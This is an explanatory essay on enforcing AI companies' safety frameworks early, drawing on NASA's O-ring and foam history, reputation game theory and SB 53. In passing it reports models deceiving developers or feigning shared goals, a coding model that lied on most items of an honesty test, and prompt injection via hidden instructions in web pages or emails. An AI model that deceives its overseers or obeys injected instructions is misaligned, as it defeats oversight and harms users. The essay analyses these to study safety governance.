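# Enforcing AI safety rules while the stakes are low

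## What does it mean to enforce a safety rule before it matters?

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety rules for themselves. The rules state how a company will test a new model for dangerous abilities, what it will tell the public, and when it will hold a model back. Some apply to every release, including models that could hardly hurt anyone, and companies have already broken some rules and rewritten others. People disagree about whether that matters when the model was harmless. One side wants strict enforcement now, arguing that companies that have waived a rule many times will not follow it once models are dangerous. The other side says that the early rules are often badly written, and that insisting on them wastes effort and discredits the rules worth keeping.

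One small safety rule is that developers should publish a safety report on the day they release a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and fifteen other developers signed commitments that included reporting publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Developers usually do this in a model card (or system card), which describes how they built and tested the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in March 2025. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). In the meantime, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

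If the spokesperson was right, the delay made nobody less safe, and outsiders only had to wait to read about tests that Google had already run. That would make this a low-stakes case, one in which keeping or breaking a rule makes little difference to safety at the time. Sixty British lawmakers signed a letter of protest anyway. One of them, Lord Browne, told Nolan that if leading companies treat such commitments as optional, the result could be a dangerous race to deploy more powerful systems without safeguards. So any harm from skipping the Gemini 2.5 Pro report would come in later cases.

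"Low-stakes" describes individual cases rather than the whole period. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea behind these rules, wrote in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. That was less clear by 2025, when several developers strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that new models had become dangerous, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Late paperwork on a minor model is still a low-stakes case, but many other cases no longer are.

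### What the rules contain and who can enforce them

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test its most capable models for danger and what it will do about the results. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include some provisions for accountability and for updating the text. Only nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

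Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to have given safeguards in place if a model has a given dangerous capability. The level of capability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold. In Karnofsky's example about weapons of mass destruction, the developer first sets the threshold. A model crosses it if its advice would give a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may release such a model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from extracting the advice, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

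Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed that line, because the test would involve making the weapon. Developers instead use easier proxies, such as questions about biology, and leave a margin for error. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the "if" condition has been met, and that judgement will matter a lot later.

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers that rise with the danger of the model. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) introduced a version that required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A safety framework may also contain an escape clause, which states when its author may stop following it. Karnofsky suggests one that would apply if a competitor who ignores such commitments is close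 to building more capable models.

Enforcement begins inside the AI company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 2026) gives the main role to a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, receives reports of noncompliance and decides how to interpret the policy. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and to someone other than the officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of these reports and must approve any change to the policy, after consulting a separate body of trustees. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures.

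People outside a company can enforce a rule only if they can see when it is broken. Anyone can notice when a company releases a model without a report, which is one reason that small rule attracts so much attention. The public can't see when a company skips an internal test. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited, partly because companies publish little and no standard audit exists.

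Regulators are the newest enforcers of AI safety rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model, so the small rule is now law for them. SB 53 protects employees working on these risks who report violations, and lets them sue if a company retaliates. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

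### Four ways to depart from a rule

People who complain that a company "broke its promise" may mean any of four things.

A breach is a violation of a rule that is in force. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a set of evaluations three days later than its policy required. An exception is permission to depart from a rule in one case while the rule stays in force, as when a board allows one model to be released before its report is ready and asks for the report within a week.

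Reinterpretation means reading a rule so that it no longer covers the case at hand. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks. That reading may well be fair, but the company chose it for itself when the other reading would have meant more work.

A revision changes the text of a rule for all later cases. Anthropic's first RSP required a comprehensive assessment every three months. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. SB 53 allows revisions, but a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

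In practice, it can be unclear whether a company has broken a rule or reinterpreted it. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model with a lying rate of 71.9 percent and said the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, counts this as ignoring the rule, and points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships.

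The four also leave different traces. A revision produces a new text, a properly granted exception produces a decision attributed to a named person, and a breach leaves a violation to point to. Reinterpretation can leave no trace, because as far as the company is concerned nothing happened. It is probably the most important of the four to watch for anyone worried about rules weakening unnoticed.

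### The argument for early strictness

An early argument for practising enforcement dates from 2023, before any company had published a safety framework. A plan then popular among AI developers was to build more capable systems step by step, use each to help make the next one safe, and pause if the next one looked dangerous. The objection was that organisations would find it hard to pause later. Someone has to notice subtle signs of danger, even though noticing them means giving up a major project. Managers have to find something for idle researchers to do. Researchers who disagree with the pause can leave and continue their work elsewhere, and staff who never believed in the risk will look for ways round the procedures. Changing a culture also takes years, and the encouraging example given was a group of hospitals that had spent about eight years reducing its accident rate. The argument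 was based on experience of running organisations, with no data from AI companies, but it explains why someone might want a company to start practising long before it has anything to pause for.

Put as premises, the case for early strictness runs:

1. An organisation's conduct in small cases shapes its own habits and other people's expectations of it.
2. The cost of complying with safety rules rises as models become more capable.
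3. A rule that an organisation first enforces when enforcement is expensive will probably fail.
4. Therefore organisations, and those who oversee them, should enforce safety rules strictly while doing so is cheap.

A crude model shows how the premises fit together. Let $c$ be what a company gives up by complying on a given occasion, and $L$ what it expects to lose by not complying, through resignations, lost credibility with governments, or a fine. The company complies when $c < L$. For a release-day report, $c$ is some staff time and perhaps a short delay. For holding back a leading model while competitors ship theirs, it could be a large share of the company's revenue. Premise 2 is that $c$ rises, so the rule survives only if $L$ rises as well. Premise 1 is a theory of where $L$ comes from, in which every kept promise adds a little to it and every waiver takes a little away.

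Little of $L$ currently comes from the law. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, so SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation equals about half an hour of revenue. The pressure to keep an expensive rule must therefore come mostly from what a company's staff and the outside world will tolerate.

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." But in 2025, within two years of the first framework and with hardly any history of enforcement, developers added safeguards that had some downside for them. A legislature could also raise $L$ immediately by raising the fine, even if nobody had practised enforcement on harmless models. The premise is easier to defend if it is limited to voluntary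 rules that no strong regulator backs.

Premise 1 bundles together several mechanisms, and they could easily have different answers. It splits into four claims that can be tested separately.

The first is that practice builds competence. A company that runs its evaluations on time for harmless models learns which steps take longer than planned and who forgets which filings. In the model, this lowers $c$ regardless of what outsiders think. If this is right, organisations that rehearse a safety procedure should carry it out better under pressure.

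The second, that exceptions shift habits, is about what staff come to see as ordinary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards as normal. If this happens in AI companies, the damage from waiving a rule builds up inside the company even if no outsider learns of the waiver.

The third claim is that an actor's conduct in small cases builds its reputation, which is what outsiders expect it to do based on what it has done. However, observers who see an actor keep a promise that costs nothing may learn very little about whether it would keep one that costs a billion dollars.

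The last claim is that early decisions set precedent. A precedent is an earlier decision or practice that later decision-makers treat as a reason to decide the same way. It can bind people who had no part in the original decision, which habits and reputation mostly cannot. Once one company has been excused from a report because its model is "not a frontier model", the next company can use the same excuse. Regulators set precedents too. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made such an allegation in September 2026. The group said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control, and that this may have violated SB 53. California's response can show other developers how seriously to take the publication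 rule, whether or not the Astra models turn out to be dangerous.

### The rival view

Early safety rules are guesses, because the people writing them do not yet know what the danger will look like or which tests will detect it. Karnofsky, who wanted more companies to adopt if-then commitments, described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Bengio and colleagues see a similar problem for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early. Strict enforcement of a bad rule uses up the time of the few people who could write a better one. It may also lead engineers who have sat through enough pointless procedures to stop taking any procedure seriously. On this view, premise 1 is true but counts against early strictness, because an organisation should use the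 period when mistakes do little harm to practise noticing and changing bad rules.

Anthropic's three-day delay is consistent with either view. The company used the extra time to improve the evaluations, judged the risk minimal, and concluded that it needed more flexibility in its policies and a better process for tracking compliance. A defender of the rival view would say that meeting the deadline would have meant worse tests. A defender of early strictness could agree, but would object that nobody requested the extra days beforehand, in writing, from someone with the authority to refuse.

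## How do tolerated exceptions become the normal standard?

The best-documented case of an organisation growing used to its own exceptions is NASA's space shuttle programme. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA had kept flying shuttles for four years after learning that hot gas could damage the seals in these joints.

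Each space shuttle booster consisted of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to hold. A layer of putty shielded both from the burning fuel. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. By that standard, even one scorched ring meant the design was not working.

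### The O-ring record

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a five-step sequence that NASA repeated launch after launch. Engineers found damage on a returned booster and treated it as a possible sign of danger. Someone officially recorded the problem. The engineers analysed it and decided the joint could tolerate that much damage. NASA then formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and came back. Each safe return became evidence for the next decision. Engineers compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted, and the original expectation of no damage gradually stopped mattering.

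The main entries in the record are below. Field joints connect the booster's segments, and a nozzle joint connects the nozzle to the rest of the motor.

| Flight | Problem | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | No mention at the next flight's top-level launch review |
| STS-6, April 1983 | Before launch, tests showed that the secondary ring might not seal | Waiver of the rule that systems must survive one failure |
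| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | "Not a constraint to future launches" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Hot gas passed the primary ring in two field joints and both nozzle joints | "Acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and the secondary ring eroded | A "launch constraint", which NASA waived for the next six flights |
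| 51-L (Challenger), January 1986 | Record cold at launch | No waiver, because staff had marked the constraint as closed by mistake |

The 1983 waiver was clearly an exception. NASA had learned that the joint bent open as pressure rose, so the secondary ring could lose contact. In December 1982 it reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle with no reliable backup. The justification for flying anyway rested on tests and on a similar joint on the Titan rocket, which had worked with a single ring. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, later told the Commission that the booster had seemed "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Two years after the waiver, NASA's top-level review accepted the damage to 51-C partly on grounds of "redundancy", although NASA had needed the waiver because the joint lacked it.

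Flights continued after 41-B because engineers calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at worst, and a ring had still sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 percent. Then a ring on 51-B lost 0.171 inches. NASA and Thiokol blamed a weak leak test. They thought the putty had hidden a bad seal during the test, so they raised the test pressure. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in steps, the share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Both organisations knew about this side effect and accepted it to be sure that the ring could seal.

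Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed the launch constraint in July 1985 and then waived it flight by flight. He told the Commission that the procedure was to check whether the latest damage fell within past experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any briefing document for the launch reviews.

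On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. That was the joint temperature on flight 51-C, when hot gas got past four primary O-rings. So even the engineers who objected were using a flight with serious damage as their benchmark for what was acceptable. Their managers overruled them, and Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F.

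### Production pressure and structural secrecy

Vaughan points to two conditions beyond repetition to explain why nobody stepped in, and calls one of them the "culture of production". The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget and measured its success by efficiency, and NASA had promised a fast launch schedule to keep its funding. Engineers and managers both saw trade-offs between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of their work. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. When a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster, whereas eroded rings cost very little.

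Her other condition is "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation divides work and passes on information hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody means to hide it. Engineers at the lowest level of NASA's launch review argued for whole days over thick packs of charts. By the top level, this had become two pages and ten minutes. An 18-page analysis of 51-C, which named cold as a factor, shrank to a single page that left out temperature. Independent safety inspectors visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already called it serious. (Structural secrecy may also help to explain why AI companies sometimes change their safety policies without announcing it.)

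Nobody had examined the full record either. The managers who discussed temperature that night compared only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights, using only data NASA already had, and found that field joints had suffered damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F or colder.

### Rules for breaking rules

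Vaughan had chosen Challenger because she wanted to study misconduct, but after reading the archives she concluded that conformity had caused the disaster. Members of the Commission had thought that "waiving" a launch constraint meant ignoring it. At NASA, a constraint guaranteed an extra review but did not by itself stop a launch, and a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after that review. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the risk assessments that supported earlier decisions to accept the risk.

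An inspector who checked each of NASA's acceptances of damage for an analysis and the right signatures would have passed most of them, so stricter enforcement of those requirements would have stopped few. Each acceptance was formally an exception, but together they changed the standard from "no damage" to "no more damage than we have seen before", without anyone having to propose or defend the change.

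Vaughan's claim that NASA followed its rules is a little too strong. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, and the Commission found that they had not done so. The 1981 erosion never received a tracking number, although other faults did. If NASA had strictly enforced these reporting rules, more people would have known about the problem. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the backup was unreliable.

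NASA could not have banned exceptions without permanently grounding the shuttle. Vaughan counts more than 700 shuttle parts in the same danger category as the boosters, and the Presidential Commission explains that any part without a fail-safe design needed a waiver. Stricter rules for repeated waivers would have been more useful. For example, after the second waiver in a row, NASA could have required someone outside the booster project to compare the damage with the original design and decide whether to keep flying.

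### Did NASA learn?

Seventeen years and 87 missions later, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on February 1, 2003, and another seven people died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history of the foam much like that of the O-rings. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but the shuttle's heat tiles needed repairs after every flight anyway, so managers came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. When a large piece struck a booster in October 2002, they gave it a lower status than earlier strikes, then postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight.

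NASA made many changes after Challenger, but managers later undid a lot of them. One change that remained was to label familiar faults "in-family" so that engineers could concentrate on new ones. This made things worse, because a fault got less attention the more often it came back. NASA still stopped launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and cracked parts that had an obvious link to losing a shuttle.

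Columbia was not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote the chapter that compares it with Challenger, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. Her 1996 book on Challenger is better evidence. She warned there that replacing people would not prevent another accident, because their successors would face the same pressures, and that budget cuts were already bringing those pressures back. Another accident was a fairly safe prediction for such a risky vehicle, but she did identify the conditions in advance.

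Critics of NASA's later return to flight wrote, in a text published by SpaceRef, that when requirements turn into "goals" as soon as they become difficult, everyone learns "that nothing is mandatory". This is close to the argument for being strict early. The critics also advised NASA to work out what was feasible before it promised anything. Their advice suits AI companies too, since a company that promises too much will soon be granting itself exceptions.

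### Drift towards the boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general model in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. If the point crosses the first, the organisation goes bankrupt. If it crosses the second, staff have more work than they can bear, and if it crosses the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers push the point away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from overwork, and both tend to move it towards the safety boundary. People feel the pressure of money and workload every day, but they may not notice the safety boundary until they have crossed it.

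Extra layers of protection can make this worse. If a plant has four safeguards and somebody skips one, nothing happens, so the shortcut looks harmless. People elsewhere in the plant may be skipping the other three for equally sensible reasons. Unlike in Vaughan's account, nobody needs to analyse or approve these shortcuts.

Rasmussen wanted organisations to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it, rather than fight every departure from procedure. This partly supports both sides of the argument about early strictness. Low-stakes cases are good for practice, but the practice has to teach people where the danger is, and a rule about paperwork may not do that.

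### Do small lies grow?

Psychologists have tried to produce this kind of escalation in the laboratory, mostly by tempting people to lie for money. David Welsh and colleagues reported four such studies in *The Slippery Slope* (2015). In one, as they summarised it for *Harvard Business Review*, some participants could cheat for 25 cents per problem, then for a dollar, and finally for $2.50. Others could cheat for $2.50 without the build-up. About 60 percent of the first group cheated in the last round, compared with about 30 percent of the second. The first group may have had more time to learn that cheating carried no penalty, which would be a simpler explanation than a change in their moral standards.

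In four studies reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Nils Köbis and colleagues found that participants in a bribery game were more likely to commit serious corruption when the chance came all at once than when they had worked up to it through smaller acts. This is the opposite of what the cheating studies found. It was not a direct replication of them, but it makes it hard to defend a general rule that small violations lead to larger ones.

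Neil Garrett and colleagues looked for a mechanism in *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016). Eighty people advised a partner on how much money a jar of pennies held, and in some rounds they earned more by misleading the partner. Their lies grew over time when they gained, but not when only the partner did. In the 25 people who did the task in a brain scanner, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to lying with repetition, and a larger drop predicted a bigger increase in the next lie. This is one small experiment about private lies. One co-author, Dan Ariely, also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty that its journal retracted in 2021 over fabricated data, but those data came from a car insurer and have no connection with this experiment.

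*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, is the study closest to NASA's situation and the hardest to rely on. Participants acted as auditors of other people's estimates, and they accepted inflated estimates more readily when the inflation grew gradually than when it appeared suddenly. Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, and revoked her tenure in 2025. The 2009 paper was not part of that case, but it needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

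The experiments show that selfish lies sometimes escalate, but not always. They provide little evidence about Vaughan's theory either way, because NASA's engineers were not lying. The engineers believed their own analyses, so a weaker sense of guilt cannot explain what they did.

### Most drift harms nobody

Researchers study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster. The Presidential Commission was alarmed by the phrase "acceptable risk" in the booster charts, but Vaughan found the same phrase in charts for other parts throughout the programme. NASA accepted known flaws in many components that never destroyed a shuttle. Hindsight also affected the choice of witnesses. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching.

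This objection is right about prediction. Somebody who learns only that an organisation has normalised a deviation can't infer that an accident is coming. But it doesn't follow that the acceptances were reasonable, because a run of successes is weak evidence about a rare failure. Suppose that each shuttle flight carried a 4 percent chance of disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number before Challenger, would still be

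$$(1-0.04)^{24} \approx 0.38.$$

A record like NASA's would therefore be unsurprising even if the shuttle was very dangerous. The calculation also makes the record look better than it was, because it treats all flights as alike, and none of the 24 had launched with joints anywhere near as cold as 31°F. Similarly, an AI company that skips a safeguard on ten weak models without incident has learned roughly nothing about skipping it on a model that could help someone build a weapon.

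Another objection is that some departures from procedure are good judgement. While the shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers at the Kennedy Space Center asked the Defense Department for pictures of the damaged area without going through the shuttle programme's managers. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the managers cancelled the request, apologised for the failure to use "proper channels" and promised to prevent it from happening again. They were strict about a small violation of protocol by people trying to find out whether the crew was in danger.

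The O-ring waivers and the request for pictures both departed from normal procedure, but the waivers let NASA carry on without understanding a problem, while the pictures would have helped it understand one. Whether a departure helps people understand a problem seems a better guide to how strictly to treat it than how far it strays from the written procedure. The same test also supports letting people report problems without blame.

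### From shuttles to AI products

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products, in an essay that Willison (2025) discusses in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page or an email. Models do not reliably ignore such instructions, but companies still let models take consequential actions based on untrusted text, and some drop human checks because nothing went wrong last time. He writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

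The comparison with NASA holds only in part. NASA had a written standard and analysed each departure from it, whereas a company that stops checking a model's actions may never have had a standard, which is closer to Rasmussen's drift. Unlike O-ring failures, attacks happen when someone chooses to act, so a year without attacks may only mean that nobody has yet found the product worth attacking.

One proposal would keep the standard from slipping by having AI companies follow "retroactive" if-then commitments, which are promises people would plausibly have made a few years ago if asked. In 2020, for instance, people might have agreed to pause development if a model appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their goals. Supporters argue that models have since done these things or come close, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies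 have put them in place. In their view, a model that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop, even if people disagree about whether it quite met the condition.

The proposal addresses the ratchet Vaughan describes, in which each decision became the baseline for the next. But nobody made these promises in 2020, and a person choosing them today can pick ones whose thresholds models have already crossed. Some old thresholds would also have been mistakes, because the people setting them knew much less about how the models would behave. A pause that lasts until researchers agree could also last indefinitely.

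AI companies have had dated safety commitments since 2023, so a company that wants to accept a new risk could compare it with the earliest version of its own rule and write down what it has learned since. Finding that the old test measured the wrong thing would be a good reason to depart from the rule, but it would not be enough that earlier departures had caused no harm, which was NASA's reasoning with the space shuttle.

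## When does keeping a small promise make a large one believable?

NASA's engineers lowered their standard without noticing, but an AI company could break a safety promise knowingly, because by the time the promise matters, keeping it would mean giving up too much. Outsiders who fear this look at how the company behaves when the stakes are low to try to predict how it will behave later. Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1970s, with examples such as flood defences and price wars. Their answers support being strict early, but in a narrower range of cases than defenders of this approach usually have in mind.

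### Time inconsistency

Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there, and people who believed it would stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's better choice is to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. Kydland and Prescott (1977) used this example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* to explain what economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but not the best one to follow when the time comes. They also used the example of patents, which encourage people to invent things, although once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it.

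Kydland and Prescott stress that officials can weigh the whole future at every step and still end up with the worse result. This happens because nothing makes later officials consider how people's expectations of their policy affected what those people did years earlier.

A safety promise can fail in the same way. In 2023, a promise to hold back a dangerous model could attract staff, reassure governments and perhaps lead competitors to promise the same. By the time the company has trained such a model, it has already received most of those benefits, and keeping the promise would mostly hurt it. A careful board may then decide to release the model, even if the company made the promise sincerely. Outsiders could foresee this in 2023, so they had reason to doubt the promise from the start.

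Kydland and Prescott wanted policymakers to follow fixed rules instead of choosing the best action each time. They thought the rules should be simple enough that everyone would notice when policymakers broke them. They also suggested that new rules for taxes and money should take effect only after two years, so that nobody could rewrite them to suit the moment.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies similar ideas to a different promise, that the United States would not use a decisive lead in AI to overpower its adversaries. A commitment is credible if the other side believes it. The United States could give a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible, or send a "costly signal", which uses costs to reveal its intentions or change its incentives. Anthropic's policy was never a foreclosure guarantee. Karnofsky conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy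 v3* that readers could easily get the impression that the company had irrevocably bound itself, although it had always been able to revise the text. When a company can revise its promise, outsiders have to judge that promise largely by the company's conduct.

### The chain store and its rivals

Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) contains an argument that conduct in early cases should not matter. A chain store has branches in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which costs both money. Common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

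But in the last town, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will share the market, and the rival, knowing this, will open. A price war in the second-last town would also be pointless, because it cannot change what happens in the last one. The same reasoning runs back to the first town, so the chain never fights and every rival opens. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a rival who had watched the chain fight every previous rival would still expect it to share the market. Selten did not think that well-informed people would behave like this, which is why he called it a paradox.

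For a safety rule, the argument would mean that if everyone knows of a final case in which the company will break the rule, its compliance before then earns it no credibility.

Selten's result depends on rivals being completely certain about the chain's motives, and on each knowing that the others are certain too. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) dropped this assumption, as did Milgrom and Roberts at the same time. Kreps and Wilson let rivals suspect, with some small probability, that the chain is "strong", meaning that it gains from price wars. Milgrom and Roberts let them suspect that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. An ordinary chain now has a reason to fight early, because giving in even once would reveal that it is ordinary, and every later rival would open.

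Even a tiny suspicion that the chain is strong can keep rivals out. Let $b$, a number between 0 and 1, be what a rival earns if the chain shares the market, and let a price war cost the rival 1. The rival then stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is greater than $b$. In the last town only a strong chain fights, so the rival stays out if it thinks the probability that the chain is strong is above $b$. One town earlier, an ordinary chain sometimes fights too, to look strong, so a probability above $b^2$ is enough. With $n$ towns to go, the threshold is $b^n$. If $b$ is one half, a suspicion of one in a thousand keeps rivals out when more than ten towns remain.

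Reputation can work after all, but in a way that should worry anyone relying on it for safety. While many towns remain, ordinary and strong chains behave identically, so a rival who sees a price war learns nothing about which kind it faces. The ordinary chain's good record lasts until the final few towns and then breaks down. An AI company could likewise keep every safety rule for years because its reputation was valuable, then stop when it reached the model the rules were written for.

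Kreps and Wilson themselves suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by cleverly choosing what doubt to assume at the start. Their model explains how conduct in small cases could matter, but someone still has to find out what observers of AI companies actually doubt.

The story may fit a regulator even better than a company. Each developer decides whether to skip a rule, and the regulator decides whether to sue over a case that is hardly worth the expense. Suing early can be worthwhile if developers think the regulator might like to sue. However, a large developer that expects to meet the regulator many times also has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson show that both sides may then keep fighting at a loss, each waiting for the other to give in.

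### What compliance proves

A worked example shows how much outsiders can learn from a single case. Suppose they think there is a probability $m = 0.2$ that a company is truly committed to its safety rules and will always follow them. Otherwise it is an opportunist, which follows the rules only when that pays. Let $q$ be the probability that an opportunist would comply in the case at hand. If the company complies, the probability that it is committed becomes

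$$\frac{m}{m+(1-m)q}.$$

| Chance that an opportunist would comply | Belief that the company is committed, after it complies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 |

Compliance is strong evidence if hardly any opportunists would comply, but if all of them would, it proves nothing and belief stays at 0.20. $q$ depends mainly on how much a company gives up by complying. Most opportunists would publish a report on a harmless model to look responsible, but fewer would hold back a finished model for months. OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 may be examples of a similar sacrifice. Outsiders have to estimate how much a company really gave up, because one that delays a model that still has bugs has given up very little for safety.

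Many acts of compliance that require little sacrifice do not easily make up for one that requires a lot. If an opportunist has a 90 percent chance of complying each time, ten acts of compliance raise the belief from 0.20 to only 0.42. Even that is too high, because it treats each decision as independent. An opportunist who found it worthwhile to publish the first report will probably find it worthwhile to publish the tenth.

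A long record can also make outsiders careless. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) models partners who check on each other less once they have seen enough cooperation. Some opportunists in the model cooperate until the checking stops and then cheat. Trusting cooperators remain the most common type even when the stakes are high, but only if the partners expect to deal with each other for a long time.

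### What a breach proves

Outsiders can learn much more from a breach than from compliance. If a truly committed company never breaks its rules, a single breach proves that a company is an opportunist, however little the rule cost to follow. A company that complies at a cost of 5 has shown that it would lose more than 5 by a breach, which leaves open what it would do at a cost of 50, whereas a company that refuses to pay 5 will presumably refuse to pay 50. Low-cost cases can therefore expose an opportunist even though they cannot identify a committed company, and this is a better reason to watch them than the hope that repeated good conduct will eventually prove commitment.

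Real companies make mistakes, however. Suppose that a committed company still misses a deadline or misreads a rule in 5 percent of cases, while an opportunist breaks the rule in 10 percent. After one breach, the probability that the company is committed is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.05}{0.2\times 0.05+0.8\times 0.1}\approx 0.11.$$

A breach cuts the belief that a company is committed by almost half. If committed companies broke the rule by mistake as often as opportunists broke it, a breach would not change that belief.

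How a breach comes to light also matters. Suppose a committed company reports 80 percent of its breaches and an opportunist reports 20 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, a self-reported breach raises the belief to 0.33, and a hidden breach that outsiders discover lowers it to about 0.03. On these invented figures, Anthropic's admission that it had finished its evaluations three days late would count in its favour. The effect would weaken if opportunists learned to report trivial breaches and hide serious ones.

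Forgiving mistakes gives opportunists an excuse. Kreps and Wilson deliberately made reputation easy to destroy in their model, and concluded that reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) also assumes that a single misstep can destroy much of the trust built over many rounds. Treating every slip as proof of bad faith would give companies the strongest incentive to comply, but also a strong incentive to hide what went wrong.

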